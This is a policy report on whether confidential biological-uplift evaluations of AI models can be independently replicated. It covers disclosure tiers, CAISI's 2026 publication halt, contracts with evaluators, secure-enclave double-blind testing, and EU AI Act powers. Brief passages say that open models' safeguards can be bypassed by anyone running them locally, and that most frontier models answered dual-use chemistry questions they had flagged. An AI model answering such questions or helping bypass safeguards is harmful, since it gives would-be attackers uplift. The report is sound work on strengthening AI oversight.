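In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum published a brief that sorts information about biological evaluations into public, trusted-network and private tiers. The Forum recommends stricter limits for uplift studies than for most other tests. It advises discussing the methods of most published question sets openly, but keeping the in-depth methods of uplift studies private or within trusted networks. It also acknowledges that openness helps other researchers "replicate and compare studies".

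A second team inside a trusted network could thus receive a full protocol, while an equally competent university group outside it could not.

| Detail of an uplift trial | The Forum's recommendation | The Active Site trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' backgrounds and the comparison group's performance | Public | Public |
| Models tested | Public, unless this would draw attention to an exploitable weakness | Public |
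| In-depth methods | Trusted networks or private | Largely public, including the criteria for success |
| Detailed interpretation of results | Trusted networks, with some of it public if the hazard is low | Public |
| Each participant's results and conversations | No separate category | Conversations shared with SecureBio and RAND |

The Forum helped fund a trial that published much more than the Forum's own brief recommends. This is easier to defend because the tasks used low-risk materials and common techniques, so the methods revealed little sensitive information. The Forum also promises on its *AI-Bio Workstream* page to publish only after careful expert review, which the trial had. Other teams that choose similarly low-risk tasks may also be able to publish most of their methods.

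The last row matters most for replication. The brief has a category for private datasets, but it doesn't mention participant-level results or conversations. An institute requesting them under the tiers would have to argue about which tier they belong in.

The STREAM standard doesn't fill this gap. Its 28 criteria cover the threat a test addresses, how evaluators built and marked the test, how they drew out the model's abilities, how the model and humans performed, and what the results mean. Evaluators get full, half or no credit for each. One criterion gives credit for stating in advance what result would prove the conclusion wrong, which would be valuable in any uplift trial. But McCaslin and colleagues designed the first version for question sets and caution that meeting it isn't sufficient for uplift studies, for which they offer only preliminary guidance. *What do model reports say about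 their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard, and it also looked at question sets.

Medicine has a more suitable model in CONSORT, a set of reporting guidelines for randomised trials that set out how researchers should account for every participant, including those who dropped out. Hong and colleagues followed the 2025 version, so readers can see that 25 participants left early or missed too many sessions, and that the main analysis counted them as failures. Without that information, a second team that excluded its dropouts would get higher success rates and might mistake the difference for a real one.

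STREAM's idea of a public statement by an independent body could still work for uplift trials. For example, UK AISI could examine the marking scheme from an Anthropic trial and state publicly whether it was sound. This would be useful, but it would only check the trial's documents.

### Two trials against the six requirements

The table applies the earlier requirements for replication to the Active Site trial and to Anthropic's trial with Claude Opus 4.5.

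| Requirement | Active Site trial | Anthropic's Opus 4.5 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Same model version | Models named, but they changed during the trial and ran without classifiers | Model named; a version without safeguards would need Anthropic's consent |
| Full protocol | Mostly public | Described in the system card; no full protocol published |
| Items and scoring rules | Tasks and criteria for success public | No full set of tasks or marking scheme published |
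| Item-level results | Conversations shared with two organisations; wider access to participants' results unclear | Not disclosed |
| Independent second team | A re-analysis by organisations that had helped with the trial; no new trial | None disclosed |
| Right to report disagreement | Anyone can criticise the public material; terms for the conversations not disclosed | Not disclosed |

A determined team with about $2 million could run a trial close to Active Site's, though it would have to use newer models. This would test a different question, because a larger effect could come from better models, more experienced users or chance. To separate these causes, the team could add a third group that used the 2025 models, if the developers still supplied them. According to the METR post, adding another model is straightforward once a team has recruited participants. However, a third group would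 need enough participants of its own.

To repeat Anthropic's trial, a second team would first have to negotiate access to the tasks and marking scheme, or write its own.

### Has a second team repeated a trial in confidence?

No second team appears to have published a repeat of the Active Site trial or of any developer's confidential uplift trial. The closest to an independent check is a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a separate experiment on a similar question. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried a different, harmless task with or without an AI model. The results favoured AI but were not statistically significant, and a significant result was unlikely with only ten people.

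No repeated uplift trial has been published, but some may have been done privately. A developer could have given its tasks and marking scheme to a government institute, which could have recruited a dozen biologists under non-disclosure agreements and reported back within weeks. Outsiders would probably never hear of it. The Forum's tiers allow such an exchange, and UK AISI's practice of briefing allies and companies shows that it has the channels for one.

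A secret repeat of the full laboratory trial is much less likely. Active Site recruited through universities, social media and community events, and a second team looking for 150 beginners would also have to advertise. It would need a laboratory for two months and several specialists in a field that has few of them. CAISI has a small budget and would struggle to run such a trial alone. A defence agency with its own laboratories and cleared staff might still be able to repeat the trial in secret.

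Active Site says it is committed to repeating its own trial, and the METR post proposes a new trial about every six months. Repeated trials would show how the risk changes as models improve, but a trial by the same team wouldn't be an independent check.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They had expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks in the first trial, so their numbers deserve some caution. Still, few governments would want to act on a fivefold result from only one team.

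Britain may soon have a lab that could check an uplift trial's results. The new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google DeepMind plans to provide access to its models, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab aims to speed up medical research and to prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but neither aim commits it to running uplift trials. If it does run them, up to two-thirds of its money could come from companies whose models it is testing, so it would need firm guarantees that those companies can't stop a trial or delay its results.

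## Who may publish or withhold an evaluation result

A company that pays for a biological trial, or supplies the model, could keep the testers from seeing some of the data, press them to change a number, or stop them from publishing. Seeing a result, correcting it and publishing it are separate powers, and an agreement can grant one without the others. A biologist employed by a developer might read every record of a trial and persuade her colleagues to fix a marking error, yet have no right to tell anyone outside the company what the trial found.

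### Who holds each power

| Report | Who sees the full result | Who can correct it | Who decides whether to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's report on its own tests | The developer and anyone it tells | The developer | The developer |
| UK AISI's report on a closed model | UK AISI; the developer gets findings | UK AISI, perhaps after comments from the developer | UK AISI, within its contract with the developer |
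| CAISI's report on a closed model | CAISI; the developer gets findings, and other US agencies may take part | CAISI, perhaps after comments from the developer | CAISI, within its contract and subject to the White House |
| Either institute's report on an open model | The institute and anyone it tells | The institute | The institute, with no developer's contract to satisfy; CAISI is still subject to the White House |

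A developer also decides what its report includes about tests run by outside groups. OpenAI, for example, left the two institutes' results out of its o1 system card.

The UK AI Security Institute publishes evaluation results in its own name. In July 2026, it released cyber results for two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and cited similar internal testing from 2025. The institute can therefore hold a result for months and publish it when there is something to compare it with.

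For closed models, a developer may have a right to review the draft. This could be a right to comment, which only lets it point out mistakes, or a right to remove proprietary information. A right to remove information comes close to a veto if the developer decides what counts as proprietary, since even a test score might qualify. Outsiders don't know which of these rights any developer has, because the institutes' contracts are unpublished. In 2024 the institutes gave Anthropic and OpenAI their initial findings before publishing anything, so both companies had a chance to object to errors.

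### The June 2026 halt to CAISI's publications

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while the administration implemented Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed a week earlier. The Journal's sources, described as people familiar with the matter, named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. Hindustan Times reprinted the story under the title *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

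That explains the intended length of the halt better than the reasons for it. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarising the Journal's story, links the halt to growing concern that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The Journal's sources also described a struggle over who controls testing. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted more emphasis on security, while some other officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. In her quoted remarks, the White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and said that the administration was working closely together, but she neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

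CAISI's announcement of its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI disappeared in May. According to the story, White House officials had told CAISI to take it down while they completed the order.

CAISI lost the power to publish evaluation results but could still see them, since it went on testing models and working with other agencies. The Journal's sources thought this loss alone had put the centre's future in jeopardy. A national-security memo from the same week mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats, but not CAISI. OpenAI argued for giving the centre more resources and responsibilities. It had a commercial reason to prefer CAISI, since analysts expected developers to worry that security officials would slow their releases.

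The halt was partial. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese open model, came out on 17 July, nine days after CAISI finished it. It even includes a finding that, according to CAISI's summary (2026), GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American comparison models. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3.

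Both July reports concern Chinese open models, which are the easiest kind to write about in public. Anyone who runs such a model on their own computers can bypass its safeguards, so reporting that the safeguards are weak gives an attacker little help. CAISI also doesn't need the developers' goodwill to test their next models. Officials may have exempted Chinese models from the halt or cleared the two reports individually.

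### Two letters from Congress

Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, on 26 June. He argued that open findings help later researchers, and that CAISI's work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He also accepted much of the case for secrecy, praising the National Security Agency's expertise and warning that adversaries could steal American technology. He asked the administration to let CAISI continue its work and, "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published", which left officials to decide how much to publish.

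Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, sent a sharper letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August, which the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP published. He complained that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, even though it is supposed to publish such evaluations "as appropriate" under the administration's own AI Action Plan. CAISI's July releases are consistent with his complaint. Its key findings on GLM-5.2 cover capabilities, safeguards and security, and its Kimi K3 assessment covers only cyberattacks.

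Khanna asked for the specific justification, by 1 September, for blocking CAISI's reports, removing the documents about its testing agreements and replacing its leaders. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and the White House did not respond to the agency's specific questions about the centre. The administration had finished the order's testing framework in early August. If the halt was only meant to cover the order's implementation, then by November either it had outlasted its stated purpose or the administration considered the implementation unfinished.

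### Leadership and the reporting line

Two CAISI directors left in 2026. In April, the White House asked Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign after four days in the job. Some officials attributed the request to the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after about three months. The Associated Press reports that Fall resigned, while Khanna's letter calls his departure a resignation in one place and an ousting in another. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has since also served as CAISI's acting head.

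The centre is still formally part of the Commerce Department. However, Reuters, citing The Information, reported that about six months before October, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage it with him. If so, Cairncross may already have had a role in running the centre when he reportedly helped to stop its publications. Under the October plan, three of its senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

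Critics of this arrangement worry that the White House could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the AI industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right, since CAISI might reach decision-makers more easily but struggle to publish results that embarrass them.

A bill in Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. That would make the centre harder to abolish, but Transformer's July account of the bill does not mention a right to publish evaluation results.

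### What has changed since

CAISI has continued to publish guidance. On 24 November, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), it requested comments by 22 February on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people (SI stands for "super intelligence"). NIST also lists guidance from the centre on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation. The Associated Press's description of the centre was therefore too broad by late November. However, guidance on methods needn't reveal how any particular model performed, so CAISI could publish it even if model assessments had halted.

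Outsiders can also try to force publication. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) reports that the group Protect Democracy filed a freedom-of-information request and a lawsuit over the unpublished testing framework. The government produced 132 pages, but Marcus describes the framework as only "very partly" revealed. A request for a developer's test results would also face the exemptions for trade secrets and classified information.

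### Does correcting errors require publication?

A defender of the halt can argue that an institute doesn't need to publish a result to find out that it is wrong. On this view, a secret result is as reliable as a public one if four conditions hold:

1. The people who make decisions based on the result see it.
2. Someone competent and independent sees the method.
3. That person has a reason to look for errors.
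4. Corrections reach everyone who relied on the result.

The argument works only if all four hold. If each held in 80% of cases, independently of the others, all four would hold in about 41% of cases (0.8⁴). The true share would be higher if well-run agencies tend to satisfy them together.

Decision-makers may ignore an evaluation result even when it reaches them. In June 2026 the US government restricted two Anthropic models. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the technology days earlier and that Fall was briefed on it, but the centre's evaluations apparently had little influence. Officials and business leaders whom the president listens to largely determined the outcome.

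The security reply, that a public report wouldn't have made those officials listen either, may well be right, although public criticism can make a finding harder to ignore. But it leaves out people outside government who have decisions to make. A hospital choosing between GLM-5.2 and an American model needs to know about weak safeguards, and officials can't brief every such buyer in secret. Budd raised this problem in the letter praising CAISI's public reports on DeepSeek.

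The case for secrecy is stronger for checking the method, because a few people with good access can be more likely to find an error than a crowd without it. In the international network's arithmetic exercise, three institutes got different scores, exchanged their logs and found the faults without help from outside readers. As an invented example, suppose three reviewers with full logs each have a 50% chance of finding a particular error, while a hundred outside readers who see only a summary each have a 1% chance. If everyone works independently, the chance that at least one person finds the error is 87.5% for the reviewers and about 63% for the outside readers.

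The calculation assumes that the reviewers work independently, which is harder to arrange in secret. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* quotes a former federal official who said that earlier government testing involved "a lot of hand holding" by AI companies, which explained what they expected their models to do. Testers who rely on such explanations may overlook the same things as the developer.

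Internal review evidently missed two conflicting scores for the same tasks in the o1 report, though any careful reader can see them. A security official could answer that other agencies can supply reviewers with clearances, as when specialists from two American agencies read transcripts from the o1 tests, but those specialists worked for the same government as CAISI.

A reviewer also needs a reason to look hard for errors. A developer gains from finding errors that make its model seem dangerous, but may lose from finding ones that make it seem safe. OpenAI's staff did check a grader whose mistakes had made OpenAI's own models look better, so good faith has some effect. But they were also about to publish claims about Anthropic's models, which Anthropic could have disputed in public. A CAISI scientist who finds that an American model is more dangerous than a secret report indicated has no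 outside audience that could respond, and may have to give the White House the bad news.

Governments could create an incentive to find errors in a confidential evaluation by paying a second team to prove the first one wrong. Reviewers who work in secret also have no reason to exaggerate a small mistake for publicity. Both points have merit, but the officials who want to withhold a result may also choose and pay the second team.

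Keeping a result confidential can make it easier to correct, because an agency that keeps a list of recipients can write to each of them. Most readers of a web page never return to it. The Kimi K3 assessment, for example, is marked as updated on 12 August, and someone who read it on 23 July would have had little reason to look again.

People also rely on results they have never seen. When a British minister confirmed that UK AISI had tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release, some listeners may have assumed that the models passed. If the institute later discovered a fault in its test, a correction sent only to the recipients of the results would not reach those listeners. Officials could issue a short public correction that left out the sensitive details, but that would still be a form of publication.

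The argument for correction without publication is strongest for a finding such as a jailbreak, because the developer can confirm it by trying it, wants to fix it, and is the main party relying on the information. The argument is much weaker for a secret trial that finds no biological uplift. The public may depend on that result without knowing its details, and few of the people who can see it would want to find an error in it.

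### Private and embedded evaluators

A private evaluator's right to publish results on an unreleased model depends on its contract with the developer. One contract might let the evaluator publish after giving the company a month to comment, while another might require the company's approval for every sentence. A system card could describe both arrangements as external testing.

Private organisations can publish results when a government partner doesn't. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, released DualChem on 28 October 2026. Scale developed DualChem under a partnership with CAISI, and it has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. The company tested about 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%.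 Models usually answered questions even when they had identified them as potentially dual-use.

More than four months after CAISI's own assessments reportedly stopped, Scale published results from a test developed with CAISI. Scale keeps the questions private to prevent developers from training models on them, so other teams can't repeat the test without its permission. Scale's research lead said the company wanted to study how much models could help a novice, but the reported scores measure only the models' own answers.

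In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic, in an essay on slowing AI development, to hosting embedded outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could see much more than a tester with an account and a few days, perhaps including internal test results and versions of a model that are never released. They could also correct mistakes quickly by talking to the team responsible.

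Giving embedded evaluators access like an employee's doesn't give them a right to publish, because employees usually have to keep what they see at work confidential. Unless their contracts provide otherwise, these evaluators could be less free than other outsiders to disclose what they find, despite knowing more. They may also come to share the assumptions of the people they work with, which would make them less useful as an independent check.

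Two months after the promises, the Associated Press reported that Amodei and Altman were promoting independent evaluation firms, but that the AI companies could still limit the firms' access or do without their evaluations. The outside auditors promised under the White House Accord are a separate arrangement.

Even if its contract clearly allows publication, an evaluator that hopes for more work may soften a finding without being asked, because the developer can end its access. Developers can reply that they must be able to remove an evaluator who leaks secrets or works carelessly, and that dismissing one for an unwelcome result would damage their reputation. But their reputation suffers only if outsiders find out. If the evaluator has to keep its dismissal confidential, it will stop appearing in the developer's reports and readers won't know why.

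Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if companies hire their own evaluators. One answer is that a company can't fire a government institute. But companies give access voluntarily in Britain and the United States, so a company can decline to provide its next model, as Anthropic did when it released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to UK AISI.

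## Contract terms and secure methods that would permit replication

A developer that lets a government test its model can agree in the same contract to let a second team repeat the test. No published agreement between a developer and an institute contains such a promise, though an unpublished one may. The terms proposed here would meet the six requirements for replication, and their time limits are illustrative. Each term risks reducing access, because a developer that dislikes the terms can offer less access or none.

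### A term for each requirement

The developer would store the exact model that the first team tested, with and without its safeguards, and promise to run it again on request. Twelve months would probably be enough for a question set or an agent task. A laboratory trial needs longer, perhaps two years, since the Active Site trial took its staff more than one year. Storage is cheap, because a model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Running the model costs more, because the developer has to set aside computers and keep old software working. Theft is a more serious objection than cost, because a hostile government would most like to steal the version without safeguards, and a longer storage period gives it more time to try. The developer could keep the copy encrypted and offline until a second team asks for it, which would cause some delay.

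Before seeing any results, the first team would deposit its full protocol with a custodian, including its prompts, code, settings, number of attempts and a record of how hard it tried to draw out the model's abilities. This would stop the team from adjusting its account of the method to suit the results. Preparing the deposit would take a modest amount of staff time for a question set and a considerable amount for a trial with people. A security agency could reasonably object that a store of proven methods for getting dangerous advice out of models would be valuable to anyone who broke into it. Each institute could instead keep its own protocols and give the custodian only a hash of each one, a short string computed from the file. Altering the file would change its hash, so a second team that later received the protocol could check that it was the original.

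One clause on onward disclosure could cover both the test items and the item-level results. In a contract between a developer and UK AISI, it might read:

> UK AISI may give CAISI the test items, the scoring rules and the model's full output on each item, so that CAISI can repeat the evaluation. CAISI may not use them for any other purpose or pass them on.

CAISI would have to sign too, or accept matching duties in its own contract with the developer. This would mostly require legal work in two countries. A developer would object that a second recipient could also leak its secrets, and would be subject to another country's freedom-of-information law. The developer could ask for a list of the people who may open the files and a date by which the files must be destroyed. A security agency would want to exclude classified answer keys, which is reasonable if the contract lists the exclusions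 beforehand.

In a trial with human participants, the consent form must also allow a second team to read their records. Including this permission adds one paragraph to the form, whereas getting it afterwards means tracing every participant.

The contract would protect the second team's independence by limiting the developer's control over its conclusions. The developer might have two weeks to point out factual errors and mark trade secrets, but it could not change a score, delete a finding or end the team's access early. If the two sides disagreed about what was a trade secret, a lawyer they had chosen in advance would decide. The developer would bear the lawyer's fee and the risk that careless testers would damage a good product with a wrong report. A right to publish a reply alongside the report would reduce that risk. A security agency would want to withhold any weakness that attackers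 could exploit, and the contract could allow this until the developer had fixed the weakness or a set period had passed.

Finally, the contract could let either team report a disagreement to a designated government office, whatever secrecy the team owed the developer. It should name an office rather than a person because two CAISI directors left in 2026 alone. The official in charge would have 30 days to reply in writing. If no reply came, the team could announce that two tests of the model had conflicted, without disclosing the results. This would cost little money, but a developer could object that the announcement might alarm customers over a bug in the scoring software. The three institutes whose results on school arithmetic differed in 2024 did trace the differences to the software. The contract could therefore require the teams to compare logs before either reports a disagreement. A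 security agency might also object that attackers could learn from even a bare announcement which model to examine.

If an institute can get only one of these terms, it should choose the clause on test items and item-level results, because a second team with the saved answers can at least rescore them, even if the developer has withdrawn the model.

### How a private test can run on a private model

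Several of these objections are weaker if the parties can run a test without revealing their secrets. An evaluator who uses a developer's ordinary interface sends the developer questions it can read. If the evaluator asks for the model's weights instead, the developer has to trust the evaluator with its most valuable property. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing external testing methods protect evaluators' secrets especially poorly.

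A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents stay encrypted even against the company that owns the machine. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a developer and an evaluator can use one together:

1. One party rents and starts the enclave. The manufacturer has burned secret numbers into the chip, which uses them to derive a private key for signing messages. The chip also creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with it. That key disappears when the enclave stops.
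2. The enclave produces an attestation, a signed report of the software it is running. Each layer of software is hashed as it loads, and the chip signs the hashes.
3. Each party checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the hashes with those of software it trusts. It also sends a random number that the report must include, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.
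4. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the questions, both over encrypted connections. Each also submits code for the other to approve. Either side may black out parts of its code if a program confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
5. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test, releases the agreed outputs to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

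The attestation could also help a second team confirm the model version. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a design in which the signed report has room for extra data from the user. Each team could put a hash of the model's weights there, provided that the attested software computes the hash from the weights it loads. If the hashes matched, the teams would know they had tested the same weights without either team seeing them.

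The parties still have to trust the cloud company and the chip manufacturer. Trask and colleagues explain that the protection fails if the two collude against a user, or if the chip's secret numbers leak. The lowest layers of software are closed, so nobody outside the manufacturer can inspect them. A flaw in any layer could expose the model or the questions.

### What the pilots achieved

OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for this purpose, ran a pilot in 2024 with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the pilot used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of UK AISI's confidential questions. A researcher could write the test using invented versions of the model and the data, and the two organisations then reviewed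 and approved the code.

The whole process in the 2024 pilot took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4% of the total. People spent the rest agreeing on what to run, even though the test was tiny and nothing in it was secret. The model's architecture was visible too. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot did not reach the main goal of protecting two organisations' real secrets.

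On 27 August, Google DeepMind (2026) announced pilots that used real confidential material. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unused prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, cyberattacks and other harms. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model with its own private prompts on content that would be harmful in Singapore. The testers could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers themselves, so an enclave can give an evaluator results for each prompt as well as totals.

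The pilots' protection had gaps. Rebuilding Gemini's software entirely from open-source parts would have been too much work, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Google also owned the model, ran the cloud and operated the service that signed and verified the attestation. An evaluator who distrusted Google would be more reassured if the evaluation ran on another company's cloud.

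The model also fitted on a single Nvidia H100 chip. The largest models need many machines, and the 2024 pilot's report warns that the timing of messages between those machines could reveal details of a model. The 2026 paper, which Google and OpenMined staff co-wrote, gives neither the number of prompts nor the model's scores. It is good evidence that two organisations can keep real secrets from each other during a small test, but AVERI and Singapore used different prompts, so it isn't evidence of replication.

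NIST is also working with OpenMined on private evaluation, and that research may eventually produce a standard method that CAISI could use.

### What an enclave cannot do

If an enclave gives each team only a total score, the teams learn no more about why their results disagree than if they had emailed each other the totals.

The parties could agree on a more informative output, such as the counts that McNemar's test needs. An enclave could load both sets of item-level results and release only those counts, without revealing any questions. But someone would have to read the answers to discover that one set-up had refused every question about pathogens. The contract could specify who may open the transcripts if the scores differ by more than, say, five points.

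Hiding the questions and answers from the developer also removes a check on the evaluator, because the developer can't tell whether an alarming score comes from its model or from faulty grading. In its 2025 exchange with Anthropic, OpenAI discovered a faulty grader by reading a sample of the errors.

An enclave can't repeat a laboratory trial either. Beginners have to read the model's advice and then act on it at a bench, which took eight weeks in Active Site's trial. An enclave could hide the model's weights during the trial, but someone would still have to recruit the participants and run the laboratory. An enclave would be more useful afterwards, when it could hold the participants' conversations and results, run a second team's analysis code on them, and return only the estimates. That would be a re-analysis of old data, and the participants would still have to consent.

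An enclave also does not remove the need for a contract. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review now delay such tests more than computing does.

### American nuclear weapons laboratories

Governments already have organisations check each other's secret technical work. In the United States, the head of each national security laboratory must assess the nuclear weapons its laboratory is responsible for every year. The statute, published on GovInfo, also allows the government to set up "dual validation teams" to give the design laboratories independent evaluations of their own warheads.

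According to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, experts on a dual validation team come from a different laboratory. They have access to all surveillance and test data, run their own calculations and do experiments if they need to. Each laboratory head must have a red team, with experts from the other laboratories, to challenge the laboratory's assessment and the dual validation team's results. The laboratory heads send annual reports to the relevant cabinet secretary and the Nuclear Weapons Council by 1 December. Sandia National Laboratories' *Yearlong evaluation process verifies weapons' reliability* describes how the Sandia director's letter eventually goes to the president, who sends it to Congress.

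These rules provide an independent team, the underlying data and a known recipient for the conclusions. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) explains that the laboratories have to judge weapons by indirect evidence because they work without nuclear explosion tests. Biological uplift researchers also rely on indirect evidence, because they test with harmless substitutes. The National Academies concluded that independent assessment had increased confidence in the weapons' safety and reliability, and that it was valuable for teams to use different methods. An AI testing contract should therefore let the second team try its own method as well as repeat the first team's.

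The analogy fails mainly because of ownership. The US government owns the warheads and can order one laboratory to open its files to another, whereas an AI model belongs to a company that can refuse. Warheads also stay in service for decades, so a slow check is still useful, but a developer may replace a model within months. And the laboratories serve the same government, so they are less independent of each other than British and American testers would be.

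### The four-nation defence memorandum

A memorandum among the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia on chemical, biological and radiological defence is closer in subject. Britain had a similar memorandum with the United States and Canada by 1998, according to the UK parliamentary record (Hansard, 1998). The current version is among the four countries' defence departments and covers the research, development and acquisition of defence equipment, according to its official title as given by the Government of Canada.

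CBR MOU's *Chemical, Biological, and Radiological Defense* (2007), a brochure about the memorandum, describes task forces that usually lasted 12 to 24 months. One worked on methods for identifying chemical warfare agents, and another on test and evaluation. Longer-lasting working groups covered subjects such as detecting biological agents. The brochure also names the officials responsible in each country, and a clause on reporting disagreements needs this kind of detail.

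The memorandum now has four working groups, according to the Australian Defence Science and Technology Group's *Chemical, Biological and Radiological Defence Cooperative Program*. It expires in 2027 after a two-year extension, and the four countries are negotiating a replacement. An expiry date makes the parties review their terms. The published summary of the 2024 US–UK memorandum on AI doesn't give one.

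UK AISI and CAISI could copy the temporary task force by appointing a small group for a year to repeat one biological test, with a named lead in each country. But the four defence departments can share their own research without asking a company. They also cooperate partly to share the burden, for example by combining resources to produce a single item that suits all four, whereas replication requires two teams to do the same work. Neither the brochure nor the Australian page gives rules on onward disclosure, so they offer no wording for the most important clause.

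### What the EU can demand by law

The proposed contract terms all depend on a developer's signature, whereas the EU AI Act lets a regulator demand access. Under *Article 92*, the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, may evaluate a model to check whether its provider complies with the Act if the documents it has already requested are insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Rules published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, require at least a simple majority of the panel to support such an alert.

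| | Contract with a government institute | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Whatever the developer accepts | APIs, other technical means and source code, if the Commission requests them |
| If the developer refuses | The institute goes without | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Unreleased models | Covered if the developer agrees | Doubtful |
| Second team | Needs the developer's consent | The Commission may appoint independent experts |
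| Duty to repeat a test | None published | None in Article 92 |

The Commission's request must give its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline. A more detailed implementing regulation came into force on 10 August 2026. It covers technical access, the choice of experts and the protection of confidential information, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. At the draft stage, the law firm CMS noted that the Commission might also require access to model weights and hosting infrastructure. The technology industry association CCIA Europe called for significant improvements to the draft in its response, *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026).

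The Commission could use its power to appoint experts by asking two groups to run the same test separately. This would work best for models already on sale, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before release. Pre-deployment testing will therefore probably still need developers' consent.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code, and classified information. The Commission and member states may still exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have suitable confidentiality arrangements with those regulators. But UK AISI and CAISI aren't regulators, so it is unclear whether either could receive an AI Office result this way.

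The AI Office also lets people report problems without a developer's permission. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous channel for people with a professional connection to a model's provider, including contractors. An evaluator whose contract forbids her to report a disagreement might be able to use this channel if the disagreement suggested a breach of the Act.

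The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Three months earlier, the Commission still depended on companies to offer access to their models, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had produced no agreement on access.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Some asked about safety, security and independent external evaluations. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model under Article 92, but it does not appear to have announced any such evaluation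 by early December.
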